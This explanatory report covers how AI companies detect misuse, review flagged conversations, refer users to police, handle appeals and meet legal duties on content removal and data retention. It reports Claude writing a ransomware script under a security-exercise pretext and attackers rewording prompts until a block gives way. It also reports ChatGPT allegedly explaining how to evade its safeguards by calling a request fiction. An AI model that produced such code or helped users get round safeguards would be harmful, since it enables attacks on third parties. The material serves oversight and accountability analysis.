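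If reviewers start with the 100 of the 1,200 daily cases that have high priority scores, they can decide all 100 the same day. Because of the shortage, nobody opens the 200 lowest-ranked cases. That is acceptable only if the ranking is right, and the team can't check that by reading only the top-ranked cases.

The team could test the ranking by reserving 50 of its 1,000 daily reviews for cases drawn at random from the 250 ranked lowest. After 30 days, reviewers would have read 1,500 of 7,500 low-ranked cases. If 30 of those were serious, about 120 of the 6,000 unread cases would probably be serious too, and the team would have good reason to change the scores or hire more reviewers.

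This sample covers only content that a classifier flagged. To look for violations that the classifiers missed, the team can also sample content that scored just below the flagging threshold, where such violations are more common than in ordinary traffic.

### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer needs the flagged passage, the conversation around it, the reason for the flag and the account's earlier violations. For an unfamiliar picture, the reviewer also gets a score. *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (Technopolis News, 2026) describes the score from OpenAI's new child-abuse classifier as a guide for human reviewers.

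Nobody can read thousands of conversations from one account. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues propose having a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries. They developed the method for models that operate a computer, where each step may look harmless. Opening one email account is ordinary, for example, but opening 500 suggests a spam operation. They call the work early research. A summary can leave out the line that shows a threat was part of a story, so a reviewer should read the original before banning anyone.

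### Second opinions and training labels

Two reviewers can agree on most cases and still disagree about the ones that matter. Suppose they each judge the same 100 conversations, each dismiss 90, and agree on 90 overall. That sounds reassuring, but of the ten conversations that each wanted to act on, they had only five in common. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, here 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82:

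κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A score of 0.44 suggests the policy is unclear or the reviewers need more training. A second opinion is therefore worth getting before a ban or a report to the police, and the second reviewer should decide without seeing the first decision. Rijo reports that OpenAI consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases.

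Reviewers' decisions can go back to the developers as labels for training the next version of the classifier. A dismissal can mean that the reviewer found the conversation harmless or that they found a violation too minor to punish. The review software should record those judgements separately, or the classifier will be trained to treat minor violations as harmless. Reviewers who see the machine's score first may also tend to agree with it, in which case the next version will be trained to repeat the old one's mistakes. Hiding the score in some cases would show how much it influences reviewers.

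### Claude's self-assessment

A good priority score needs an understanding of the whole conversation, and a separate model that rereads every conversation is expensive. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic has Claude do the job itself. After each answer, software adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then records:

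- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, and of what kind
- a priority score for human review
- whether it refused
- a one-sentence explanation

The user doesn't see this exchange, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation. According to AI寒武纪, the assessment adds less than 2% to the computing because the model has just processed the conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory.

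新智元's *难怪Claude突然封号* (2026), a hostile Chinese news report, reproduces an example. A user asked for a script to encrypt a folder, supposedly for a company security exercise, and then for changes that would delete the originals, leave a ransom note and spread the program to other computers. Claude wrote the script. The assessment classed the conversation as ransomware, recorded that Claude had not refused, and gave the conversation a priority of 10, the highest. In another example, where Claude refused, the priority was 5.

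Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model, given written instructions, had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false positive rate was 1%.

These figures measure agreement with another model, not the share of real violations that self-assessment finds. Suppose there are 1,000 real violations, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them along with 200 harmless conversations. If self-assessment matches 780 of those 1,000 flags, it could have caught as few as 580 real violations, because 200 of the matches could be harmless. It could also have caught as many as 980, if all 780 matches were real and it also found the 200 violations that the stronger classifier missed. It could therefore have found anywhere from 58% to 98% of the real violations. To narrow that range, people would have to label the conversations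 without having seen either model's answer.

Training makes the problem worse. Claude first learned from assessments written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and AI寒武纪 points out that Claude picks up that model's blind spots. If the reference classifier shares them, the comparison can't reveal them.

Other results are more encouraging. In a test of four model sizes, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, at the same false positive rate. A model trained without any examples of fraud still caught at least 80% of fraud cases, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of categories.

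Self-assessment was much less effective at blocking attacks live. It cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because an attacker who sees a block can keep rewording the request until a version gets through. Anthropic therefore uses it after the answer has been sent, when the attacker learns nothing from a flag, but by then the user already has the answer, as with the ransomware script.

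A 1% false positive rate also means 10,000 wrong flags for every million harmless conversations, which is why the nightly grouping matters. The grouping led Anthropic to a single business customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. In September, it helped expose a group using Claude to automate romance and investment scams. Zhang and colleagues report that grouping found some large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. These cases show that the method is useful, but they don't show how much misuse it misses.

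### Warnings, stricter filters and suspensions

After reading a case, a reviewer chooses a penalty. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a notice rather than a suspension. Users may get one for harmful requests, attempts to get around the safeguards, or unusual patterns of use. Further violations can lead to restrictions or a permanent ban. The warning email includes a link for appeals.

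Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* describes a milder penalty. The company may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for someone who repeatedly breaks the rules, then lift the restriction after a period with few or no violations. This makes statistical sense because flags are more likely to be correct when violations are more common. At the low threshold in the earlier example, where violations were very rare, only about 1% of flags were correct. If one in 50 of a repeat offender's messages breaks the rules, 66% of the flags on those messages will be correct at the same threshold.

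ChatGPT has a harsher penalty for seeking material that sexualises children, the 24-hour suspension described earlier. The warning also explains the consequences and directs the user to specialist support, which stays available during the suspension. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI took advice from organisations including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse. OpenAI presumably expects that some people will accept help if something interrupts them early.

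OpenAI earlier described a stricter policy, under which even a request led to a report and an immediate ban. Its description of the newer approach mentions reports and account closure only for repeated violations. OpenAI may treat looking for such material differently from asking the model to produce it, or it may have become more lenient about first attempts.

### Reports to the National Center

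Companies have less discretion over child sexual abuse material, because Section 2258A of the US criminal code requires online providers to report apparent cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) when they become aware of them. NCMEC then makes the reports available to the police. The law doesn't require providers to search for the material, so a company that searches harder will report more, and a high number of reports may reflect good detection rather than a worse product.

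Reviewers have to establish what the picture or text shows and preserve enough detail for an investigator to act on. When there is evidence that a child is still being abused, OpenAI's staff investigate further and add to the report. A missed report may leave a child in danger, and a false one may lead police to an innocent parent.

### The reviewers' working conditions

Reviewers may spend hours reading threats and descriptions of abuse. OpenAI's account of its moderation covers human review in one sentence, with nothing about workloads, training or psychological support. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers hired through an OpenAI contractor took home less than $2 an hour for labelling passages about violence and abuse. The four workers it interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them. These workers were labelling training examples rather than reviewing accounts, but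 the texts were similar.

A more accurate classifier can expose reviewers to more abuse. Flags from OpenAI's new image classifier are about twice as likely to be correct, so a reviewer who looks at the same number of pictures each day would see about twice as much abuse. The improvement protects reviewers only if their employer uses it to shorten the time they spend reviewing.

Review software can protect reviewers by showing pictures small, blurred or in grey until they need more detail. Hash matching can also spare them from looking again at a picture already confirmed. Rotation to other work, access to counselling and quotas depend on the employer. Someone who must decide 100 cases in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, which is very little time to judge whether a long conversation contains a real threat.

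### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that the shooter killed their mother and half-brother, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. The shooter was found dead there.

OpenAI had banned the B.C. mass shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a statement quoted in CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, OpenAI said that both automated tools and human investigators identified misuse "in furtherance of violent activities". CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, says the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence.

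The classifier flagged the account, and people reviewed the case. Employees discussed whether to tell the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026). OpenAI said the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack.

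News reports word that threshold differently. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes it as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", while ARY News gives it as "imminent and credible risk". If the rule requires a threat to be both credible and imminent, reviewers wouldn't refer someone with a believable plan for next year.

CIPPIC reports that the shooter kept using ChatGPT through other accounts after the ban. A ban protects the public only if the company can recognise the person when they return, and it may stop the company from seeing how that person's behaviour develops.

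Later that month, OpenAI said changes it had made would have led it to tell the police, according to Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). The criteria it published in April still refer to an imminent and credible risk, but a user no longer has to spell out a target, a means and a time. Outsiders can't test OpenAI's claim without the conversations, and a rule that catches a known attacker is easier to write than one that identifies future attackers.

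In September, the magazine Mother Jones published an account of alleged conversations in which ChatGPT described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and explained how to get round its safeguards by calling the request fiction. The article doesn't describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has since asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

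### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether its new criteria increased the number. It also didn't disclose how many referrals concerned specific people, which countries received them or how many led to arrests.

OpenAI linked to news of a Brazilian farmer's case as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. The farmer is accused of telling ChatGPT about plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He must have been arrested around 20 June, so this referral wasn't one of the 200. His lawyer denies his guilt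 and objects that OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, for example if they showed that he was writing a story with ChatGPT.

Anthropic has also gone to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two referrals within six weeks and finds no published threshold for either. In August, a user told Claude on a Friday afternoon that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday. The man later told a newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested or charged him. The delay of nearly four days might have been too long had the threat been real, and an armed police visit over a joke could have been dangerous for everyone involved.

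### Should companies refer people earlier?

A company usually knows only what a person typed, so it is badly placed to decide that a threat isn't credible. An early referral passes that judgement to the police, who can check whether the person owns a gun, has threatened a neighbour or has had officers at the door before. Preventing one attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge could also justify many referrals that come to nothing.

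But there could be a great many of those. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts with violent conversations and ten of the users are planning an attack. The figures are again invented:

| Rule | Planners referred | Other people referred |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 of 10 | About 100 |
| Loose | 8 of 10 | About 1,000 |

The looser rule results in police referrals for four more planners and 900 more people who weren't planning anything. Some of the 900 would be novelists, and others would have frightening thoughts they never meant to act on. An unexpected police visit to someone in a mental health crisis can itself lead to violence. People who fear being reported may also stop confiding in the chatbot, which then can't direct them to help. In a country where the police target critics, a referral could also expose someone to persecution.

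A company can also act without calling the police. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and Constantin reports that the company is working on similar alerts for paused accounts. Parental alerts wouldn't suit a child whose parent is the danger, and they can't help with most adults.

A lower threshold for reporting users to the police is easiest to defend when the conversation names a target or mentions access to a weapon, because the police can then check something specific. Violent fantasy alone is a much weaker reason to report someone. To find the right threshold, companies would have to record how often police confirmed a threat after a referral and how often someone they decided not to report went on to hurt people. OpenAI hasn't promised to include either figure in its planned safety reports.

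## How can people complain, appeal or get content removed?

People outside the company can also start a case. A user may report a bad answer or ask the company to lift a ban. Someone who has never used the product may complain that its answers include false claims about them, and a public authority may order the company to remove something illegal. Each of these requires different evidence and leads to a different remedy.

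### Reporting a bad answer

Suppose an assistant gives a 13-year-old a diet plan of 500 calories a day, and her father wants to report it. He would do best to report it from inside the conversation if he can, because the software can then attach the answer, the messages before it and the model version. A web form captures only what he pastes in. These details matter because a reviewer who asks the assistant the same question may get a harmless answer.

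OpenAI accepts reports through ChatGPT, its store of customised chatbots (GPTs) and a web form. Staff first check the content against the company's own rules. If it doesn't break them but the reporter alleges that it is illegal, staff assess it under the law. The reporter picks a category, but staff can act under a different one, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. If they find no violation, they close the case.

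OpenAI aims to review reports "as quickly as possible" and tells the reporter about any enforcement action "as appropriate", so a reporter may hear nothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the EU form in September 2025. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported 20 answers about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). In two weeks they got one reply, which didn't identify the report it was about.

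OpenAI may have acted on some of the other reports without replying, or it may have treated 20 reports from one account as a single case. Either way, the girl would have had no decision to challenge.

Even a fast decision on a report comes after the user has read the answer. Reporting mostly helps other people, because developers can use the reported conversation to test the next model or train a classifier.

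### Contesting a block or a ban

A user who gets a refusal can usually only reword the question, because a single refused answer isn't on OpenAI's list of enforcement actions. Users can appeal against the actions on the list, such as bans, by email or through OpenAI's support service. They can also add information that the first reviewer didn't have. OpenAI may also act against people who misuse the complaints process, for example by sending plainly unfounded notices.

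Context can matter a great deal in an appeal. In the OpenAI forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, tanwe, a recruiter, describes losing an account after pasting job applicants' CVs into ChatGPT. The applicants worked in computer security, so their CVs contained phrases such as "exploit development". The appeal ended in a standard rejection, which tanwe took as a sign that nobody had read it.

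OpenAI describes a different process in its EU report for 2024, in which users can generally appeal when it terminates their accounts and a human agent reviews the appeals. A person can review a case properly and still send a standard reply, so the wording of a rejection doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the appeal. Forum posts don't show how common such rejections are either, since people who get their accounts back have little reason to post. A staff member moved tanwe's case to a support ticket.

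Individual appeals also work badly when one fault affects many accounts. A reply in another forum thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, mentions a mass suspension on 5 July 2026 that OpenAI had reported as resolved. The complaining user's appeal may have been processed before the fix, and an account that was still suspended probably needed individual review. A company that finds such a fault should reopen the appeals it already rejected, because the reviewers may have relied on the same faulty flag.

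In the second half of 2024, Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans (Anthropic, 2025). In the first half of 2025, it reported 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, according to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, an article on a site for software developers.

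About 3% of appeals succeeded in the most recent of those periods, down from 4% a year earlier. The overturned bans came to about 0.12% of all bans, but the share of mistaken bans could be much higher because there was only about one appeal for every 28 bans. Many of the banned accounts presumably belonged to spammers who opened new ones, but some people may have given up or never seen the notice. Anthropic could estimate the true error rate by having reviewers recheck a random sample of unappealed bans.

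Social media companies reverse far more of their decisions than Anthropic does. *DSA appeals*, an analysis of EU-required reports, finds that very large platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the internal complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025, or 17.7 million of 45.3 million. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of these. The comparison with Anthropic is weak, because platforms also hear complaints about single posts, while Anthropic's figures cover only whole accounts. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without disclosing their outcomes.

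### Getting a product to stop saying something about you

Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was and got a false answer. The European privacy group noyb (2025) complained on his behalf under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that requires personal data to be accurate. noyb alleges that OpenAI had answered Holmen's own complaint with a template. It acknowledges that a newer model, which can search the web, may be less likely to repeat the false statement, but points out that the original conversation still exists.

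Someone who doesn't use the product often has less evidence than a user, because the false answer about them may be in somebody else's chat. A useful complaint includes the exact question, the answer, the date and whether the product searched the web. The company also has to confirm who is asking and consider whether the public has a reason to know the information. Otherwise a politician could get an accurate account of their criminal conviction removed by calling it false.

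If the company refuses, a person in the EU can complain to a data protection authority. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) handles many complaints against OpenAI because the company's European business is based in Ireland. Some of these complaints end without a ruling. For example, the DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2026) covers one that someone lodged in the Netherlands and withdrew after a settlement.

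Requests to delete data are much more common. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) shows that the company received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024 and completed 739,248 of them, or 98%, at least in part. But deleting a user's stored chats doesn't change what the model has learned, so the 98% isn't the success rate for people in Holmen's position.

### Why an answer is harder to remove than a post

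A social media post has an address, so the platform can delete the post and use hash matching to block copies of any picture in it. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) points out that ChatGPT generates a new answer for each user. If OpenAI deletes one conversation, the model can still make the same claim to the next person who asks, probably in different words.

There may be no source to delete, because a model can invent an accusation by combining a real name with details typical of crime reports, even if nothing in its training data accused that person.

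| Remedy | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a shared item | People opening that link, picture or GPT | New answers that repeat the content |
| Filter a name or picture | Answers with that name, or copies of that picture | Nicknames, descriptions and newly generated pictures |
| Correct or block a source | Search answers based on that web page | Claims the model makes without searching |
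| Retrain the model | Many versions of the claim, for all users | Some rewordings, and any older version still in use |

Companies already delete shared items and block sources. OpenAI can disable a link to a shared conversation, restrict a GPT to the person who made it or block a reported search result. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic and its search provider block web addresses with illegal content, such as child abuse material.

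A filter that stops the product from writing a person's name takes effect quickly, but it can also affect people who never complained. If 40 people share the name, the product can't name the other 39 either. The filter could instead block the name only when it appears with the false accusation that led to the complaint. This allows most harmless uses, but the software must then recognise the accusation however it is worded.

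Retraining comes closest to fixing the model itself. Developers can train it on examples where the answer is either correct or "I don't know." They can also try machine unlearning, a group of methods for making a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. The claim could still return after either method, and both can make the model less accurate on related subjects.

The company then has to check that the fix worked, which takes more than a few tries. If the model still makes the false claim in 2% of its answers, someone who asks ten times has an 82% chance of never seeing it (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 answers in a row without the claim. The questions should also be worded differently, because a model can learn to avoid the claim for only one wording.

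### Orders from public authorities

The company decides whether content reported by a user is illegal, but when an authority with the legal power to do so orders its removal, the authority has already made that decision and the company must comply or challenge the order. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online content, a removal order has to identify the content precisely and explain why it is illegal. The company tells the authority what it did and informs the affected user, who can seek redress.

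OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* directs authorities to an online portal called Kodex, where they register with a government credential and write in English. OpenAI received no orders under the DSA in 2024 or 2025, but that count excludes ordinary notices and informal contact, so officials may still have raised concerns.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data from January to June 2026, 620 for other user data and 28 emergency requests. In the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

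The DSA gives notices from trusted flaggers priority over those from ordinary users. Trusted flaggers are bodies that a national regulator has recognised as experts in a kind of illegal content. Unlike an authority, they can't order a removal.

### Rights under the Digital Services Act

The DSA gives people different rights depending on what a service does with their content. A hosting service, which stores information at a user's request, must accept notices of illegal content. The sender should explain where the content is and why it is illegal. The service must confirm receipt, make a decision and tell the sender how to challenge it.

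If the service removes content or suspends an account, it must give the affected user a statement of reasons. The statement sets out the facts, the law or rule the user broke, any use of automation and how to appeal.

Online platforms, which are hosting services that also make users' content available to the public, have further duties. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't rely on software alone to decide the complaint. Users can also go to an independent dispute body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform. Small companies are exempt from most of the platform duties.

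ChatGPT only partly fits these categories. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that OpenAI hosts users' prompts and GPTs but not the model's answers, because users don't provide those. In their view, public GPTs make ChatGPT partly an online platform, but conversations shared by link don't yet count as published to everyone. On that reading, someone whose public GPT OpenAI removes has the strongest claim to an outside appeal, while someone who objects to an answer in a private chat has the weakest.

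OpenAI lets users challenge "certain moderation decisions" under the DSA's rules on internal complaints. Finding an outside body to hear an appeal may be harder. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Outside appeals are well established for social media. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* found that five dispute bodies had reported tens of thousands of eligible disputes and decisions.

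On 31 August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million such users over the six months to September. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and users' mental health, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

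It isn't clear how far those duties extend to chats that don't use search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. The designation will also require OpenAI to undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. It doesn't by itself give users a new right of appeal, because the DSA's right to take a dispute to an outside body applies to online platforms, not search engines.

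The audits may still show whether companies answer complaints properly. KPMG compared the 2024/2025 audit reports and found that 43% gave a negative opinion on the requirement to tell people promptly what the company decided about their notice and how to challenge it, the highest share for any requirement. CCDH's complaint about ChatGPT's reporting form therefore concerns a duty that much larger moderation operations also struggle to meet.

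OpenAI publishes its EU counts of notices, actions, appeals and reversals in spreadsheets. They are easy to misread:

- One piece of content can lead to several actions, such as hiding a GPT and closing its maker's account, so there are more actions than pieces of content.
- OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service, which makes suspensions look more common than they are.
- A median response time of "0 hours" means between 1 and 30 minutes.
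- The median for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each received. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 notices with a median of 2 hours, another has five with a median of 60, and a third has four with a median of 90. The category's figure is then 60 hours, although most people waited far less.

### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The US Take It Down Act lets people ask a platform to remove an intimate picture or video of them that was shared without their consent. The platform then has 48 hours to take it down and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced this since 19 May 2026.

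According to FTC guidance, the law covers AI-made fakes as well as real pictures, and victims can request removal without an account on the platform. The FTC advises platforms to give each request a tracking number and to explain any decision not to remove something. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. If the platform doesn't act within 48 hours, the victim can report it to the FTC, according to *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The FTC (2026) also takes complaints about platforms that offer no way to request removal.

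Whether the law covers an AI product depends on what the product does with the pictures. Under the definition quoted in an FTC warning letter (2026), a covered platform must be open to the public and must either be mainly a forum for user-generated content or regularly publish, host or make available nonconsensual intimate content.

A public feed of users' AI videos could easily count as a forum, but a private chat that draws a picture for one person doesn't look like one. A website that exists to make fake nudes might still fall under the second part of the definition, because it makes such pictures available. Mondaq notes that the FTC hasn't yet clarified the test's outer limits, and that the test applies to each service rather than to the whole company. The law could therefore cover a company's feed but not its chatbot.

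The duty to remove identical copies also gives victims less protection from AI-generated images than from real photographs. A user who still has the victim's photograph can make another fake in seconds, and it won't be identical to the one the platform removed. The victim would have to find and report the new one.

Minnesota has prohibited "nudification" technology to try to keep the pictures from being made. xAI, whose chatbot Grok has generated images of real people in bathing suits, is suing to block the law. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law, condemns such tools but considers the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional. A bill in Congress that would create a way to report AI deepfakes for removal has cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. A few senators had raised concerns about free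 speech.

### Britain, Australia and China

OpenAI has a separate form for people in Britain who think it is breaking the Online Safety Act or wrongly using automated tools to moderate content. OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* sets a target of 10 business days for reports, appeals and complaints, with more time for complex ones. The company writes back only if it needs more information or has something to add. Ofcom, the British regulator, uses complaints to decide what to investigate but doesn't settle individual cases.

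Australians can use OpenAI's form, which has the same 10-day target, or go straight to the eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator. OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act* explains that eSafety investigates cyberbullying of children, serious abuse of adults and intimate pictures shared without consent, and helps people get this material removed. The regulator also takes complaints about OpenAI itself. OpenAI doesn't say in its British or Australian guidance how often it meets the target.

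China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply directly to AI products. Providers must offer a convenient way to complain, publish their procedure and response times, and tell people the result. The measures set no deadline, so each provider chooses its own. Users can also complain to the authorities.

The Chinese rules are also meant to stop a model from generating the same content again. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. An April 2023 draft would have given providers three months to train the model not to produce the content again. The final version keeps the training requirement but drops the deadline.

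## What is recorded, for how long, and who may read it?

If the company has changed the model, the classifier or the policy since the event that led to a complaint, a reviewer needs a record from that time to settle it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes such a record as an auditable chain from the source data, through retrieval and the model's output, to the action and its effects.

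### One blocked answer

Suppose a nursing student connects a folder of lecture notes to an assistant and asks how hospitals treat a paracetamol overdose. The assistant begins to answer, then replaces the text with a helpline notice. The product might store this invented record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and time | B-20417, 3 November 2026, 19:42:07 UTC |
| Account pseudonym | u-7f31c9 |
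| Model and policy | Assistant 4.2, self-harm policy 18 |
| Input check | Self-harm classifier 9: score 0.41, threshold 0.70, passed |
| Documents retrieved | d-8812 and d-8840; live permission check passed at 19:42:05 |
| Output check | Self-harm classifier 9: score 0.83, threshold 0.80, flagged at token 212 |
| Action | Withdrew the answer and showed a helpline |
| Stored text | c-55102, due for deletion on 3 December |
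| Reviewer and outcome | None yet |

On 24 November the student complains and quotes the reference number from the notice. The reviewer can immediately rule out the input check, which the question passed, and access permissions, since the student was allowed to read both documents. The output check stopped the answer by a narrow margin.

The score doesn't show whether the block was right, so the reviewer opens the stored text and finds an ordinary description of hospital treatment. Version 18 of the policy, which applied when the student asked, allows medical education, so the block was a mistake. The company tightened the policy in version 19 on 15 November, and a reviewer who applied that version might have rejected the complaint.

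The reviewer adds a new entry with the decision, the reason and their pseudonym, and leaves the original entry unchanged. Developers can then search for other answers that classifier 9 scored just above 0.80, since other students probably ran into the same fault and never complained.

If the student had waited until Christmas to complain, the text would be gone and the reviewer would have only the score. A complaint should therefore pause deletion until the company has decided the case and the time for an appeal has passed.

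### Who can open the record

The record above contains no chat text, which is kept in a separate store with its own access rules. An engineer can therefore use the records to count how often classifier 9 blocks answers without reading anyone's conversation. The record is still sensitive, because anyone who sees a high self-harm score next to an account can draw conclusions about the person, even if the score is wrong.

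The pseudonym makes casual snooping harder. It should be a random code, and the table linking codes to accounts should be stored separately. A plain hash of the user's email address would be weaker, because anyone with a list of addresses could hash them and look for matches. Even a random code doesn't make the record anonymous, since the company can look up the account. The text may also identify the user by mentioning a workplace or a rare illness.

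Reviewers need access to their assigned cases while those cases are open. A search across many accounts should require a second person's approval. Each time someone opens a text, the software should record who opened it, the case number and the reason. This log can expose an employee who looks up a former partner, if the employee can't edit it and somebody checks it.

### Chained hashes

A company may be tempted to alter a record that makes it look bad. Chained hashes make this detectable. Software gives each record an ordinary fingerprint, or hash, which any edit would change. The fingerprint also covers the one before it:

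*h*ₙ = H(record *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose an employee changes the score in record 500 from 0.83 to 0.93 so that the block looks better justified. Record 500's new fingerprint no longer matches the one used to calculate record 501's fingerprint. The employee could hide the change by recalculating every later fingerprint, so the company should send the latest fingerprint to an outside organisation every hour or so, whose copy won't match a recalculated chain.

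The chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every block. To detect missing records, the company can compare the number of block notices the app displayed with the number of blocks in the log.

The record can hold a fingerprint computed from a user's text and a long random number, rather than the text itself, so that deleting the text doesn't break the chain. The product stores the text and the number together, outside the record. Once it deletes both, nobody can use the remaining fingerprint to test guesses about what the user wrote.

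### Finding patterns without reading chats

Safety teams also want to know what large numbers of people are doing, which would normally mean reading many chats. Anthropic's Clio uses models to do most of that reading. A model summarises each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Staff see the descriptions and group sizes. Anthropic uses the tool to measure how people use Claude and to inform its safeguards, including through research on Claude's emotional effects on users.

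For example, a sudden group of 3,000 conversations about writing messages to lonely widowers would suggest a romance scam. The tool can reveal such a group even if nobody has thought of a category for it.

The tool can't show whether a particular person broke the rules, because its summaries, like the account summaries described earlier, may omit details that would clear that person. It also has to hide very small groups to protect privacy, so a lone attacker may not appear in its results.

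These summaries reduce how much people read, but a model still has to process each conversation, and the company must still hold the text when it does.

### Retention periods at three companies

The retention periods below are for consumer accounts and come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Conversation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
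|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Until the user deletes it | No fixed limit; the user can delete it at any time | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Gone from storage within 30 days, with exceptions | No single period in the notice; chats that people have reviewed stay for up to 3 years |
| Flagged | No fixed period; may stay longer for security or legal reasons | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years | Up to 3 years if a person reviews it; some data longer to prevent abuse |

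The exceptions to deletion are broad. OpenAI can keep a deleted chat that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation also doesn't delete files that the user saved separately. Anthropic may keep chats to resolve disputes or combat violations of its policy. If a user lets Anthropic train on their chats, it may also keep de-identified data for up to five years.

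The two companies differ more in how long they keep temporary chats. OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety, while Google keeps them with the account for 72 hours. A complaint made after three weeks could therefore reach OpenAI while it still has the chat, but reach Google too late unless the user had sent feedback. When a user sends feedback, Google also collects their chats from the last 24 hours. It keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the account. Disconnecting it protects the user's privacy but could make the conversation hard to find if the user later asks about it.

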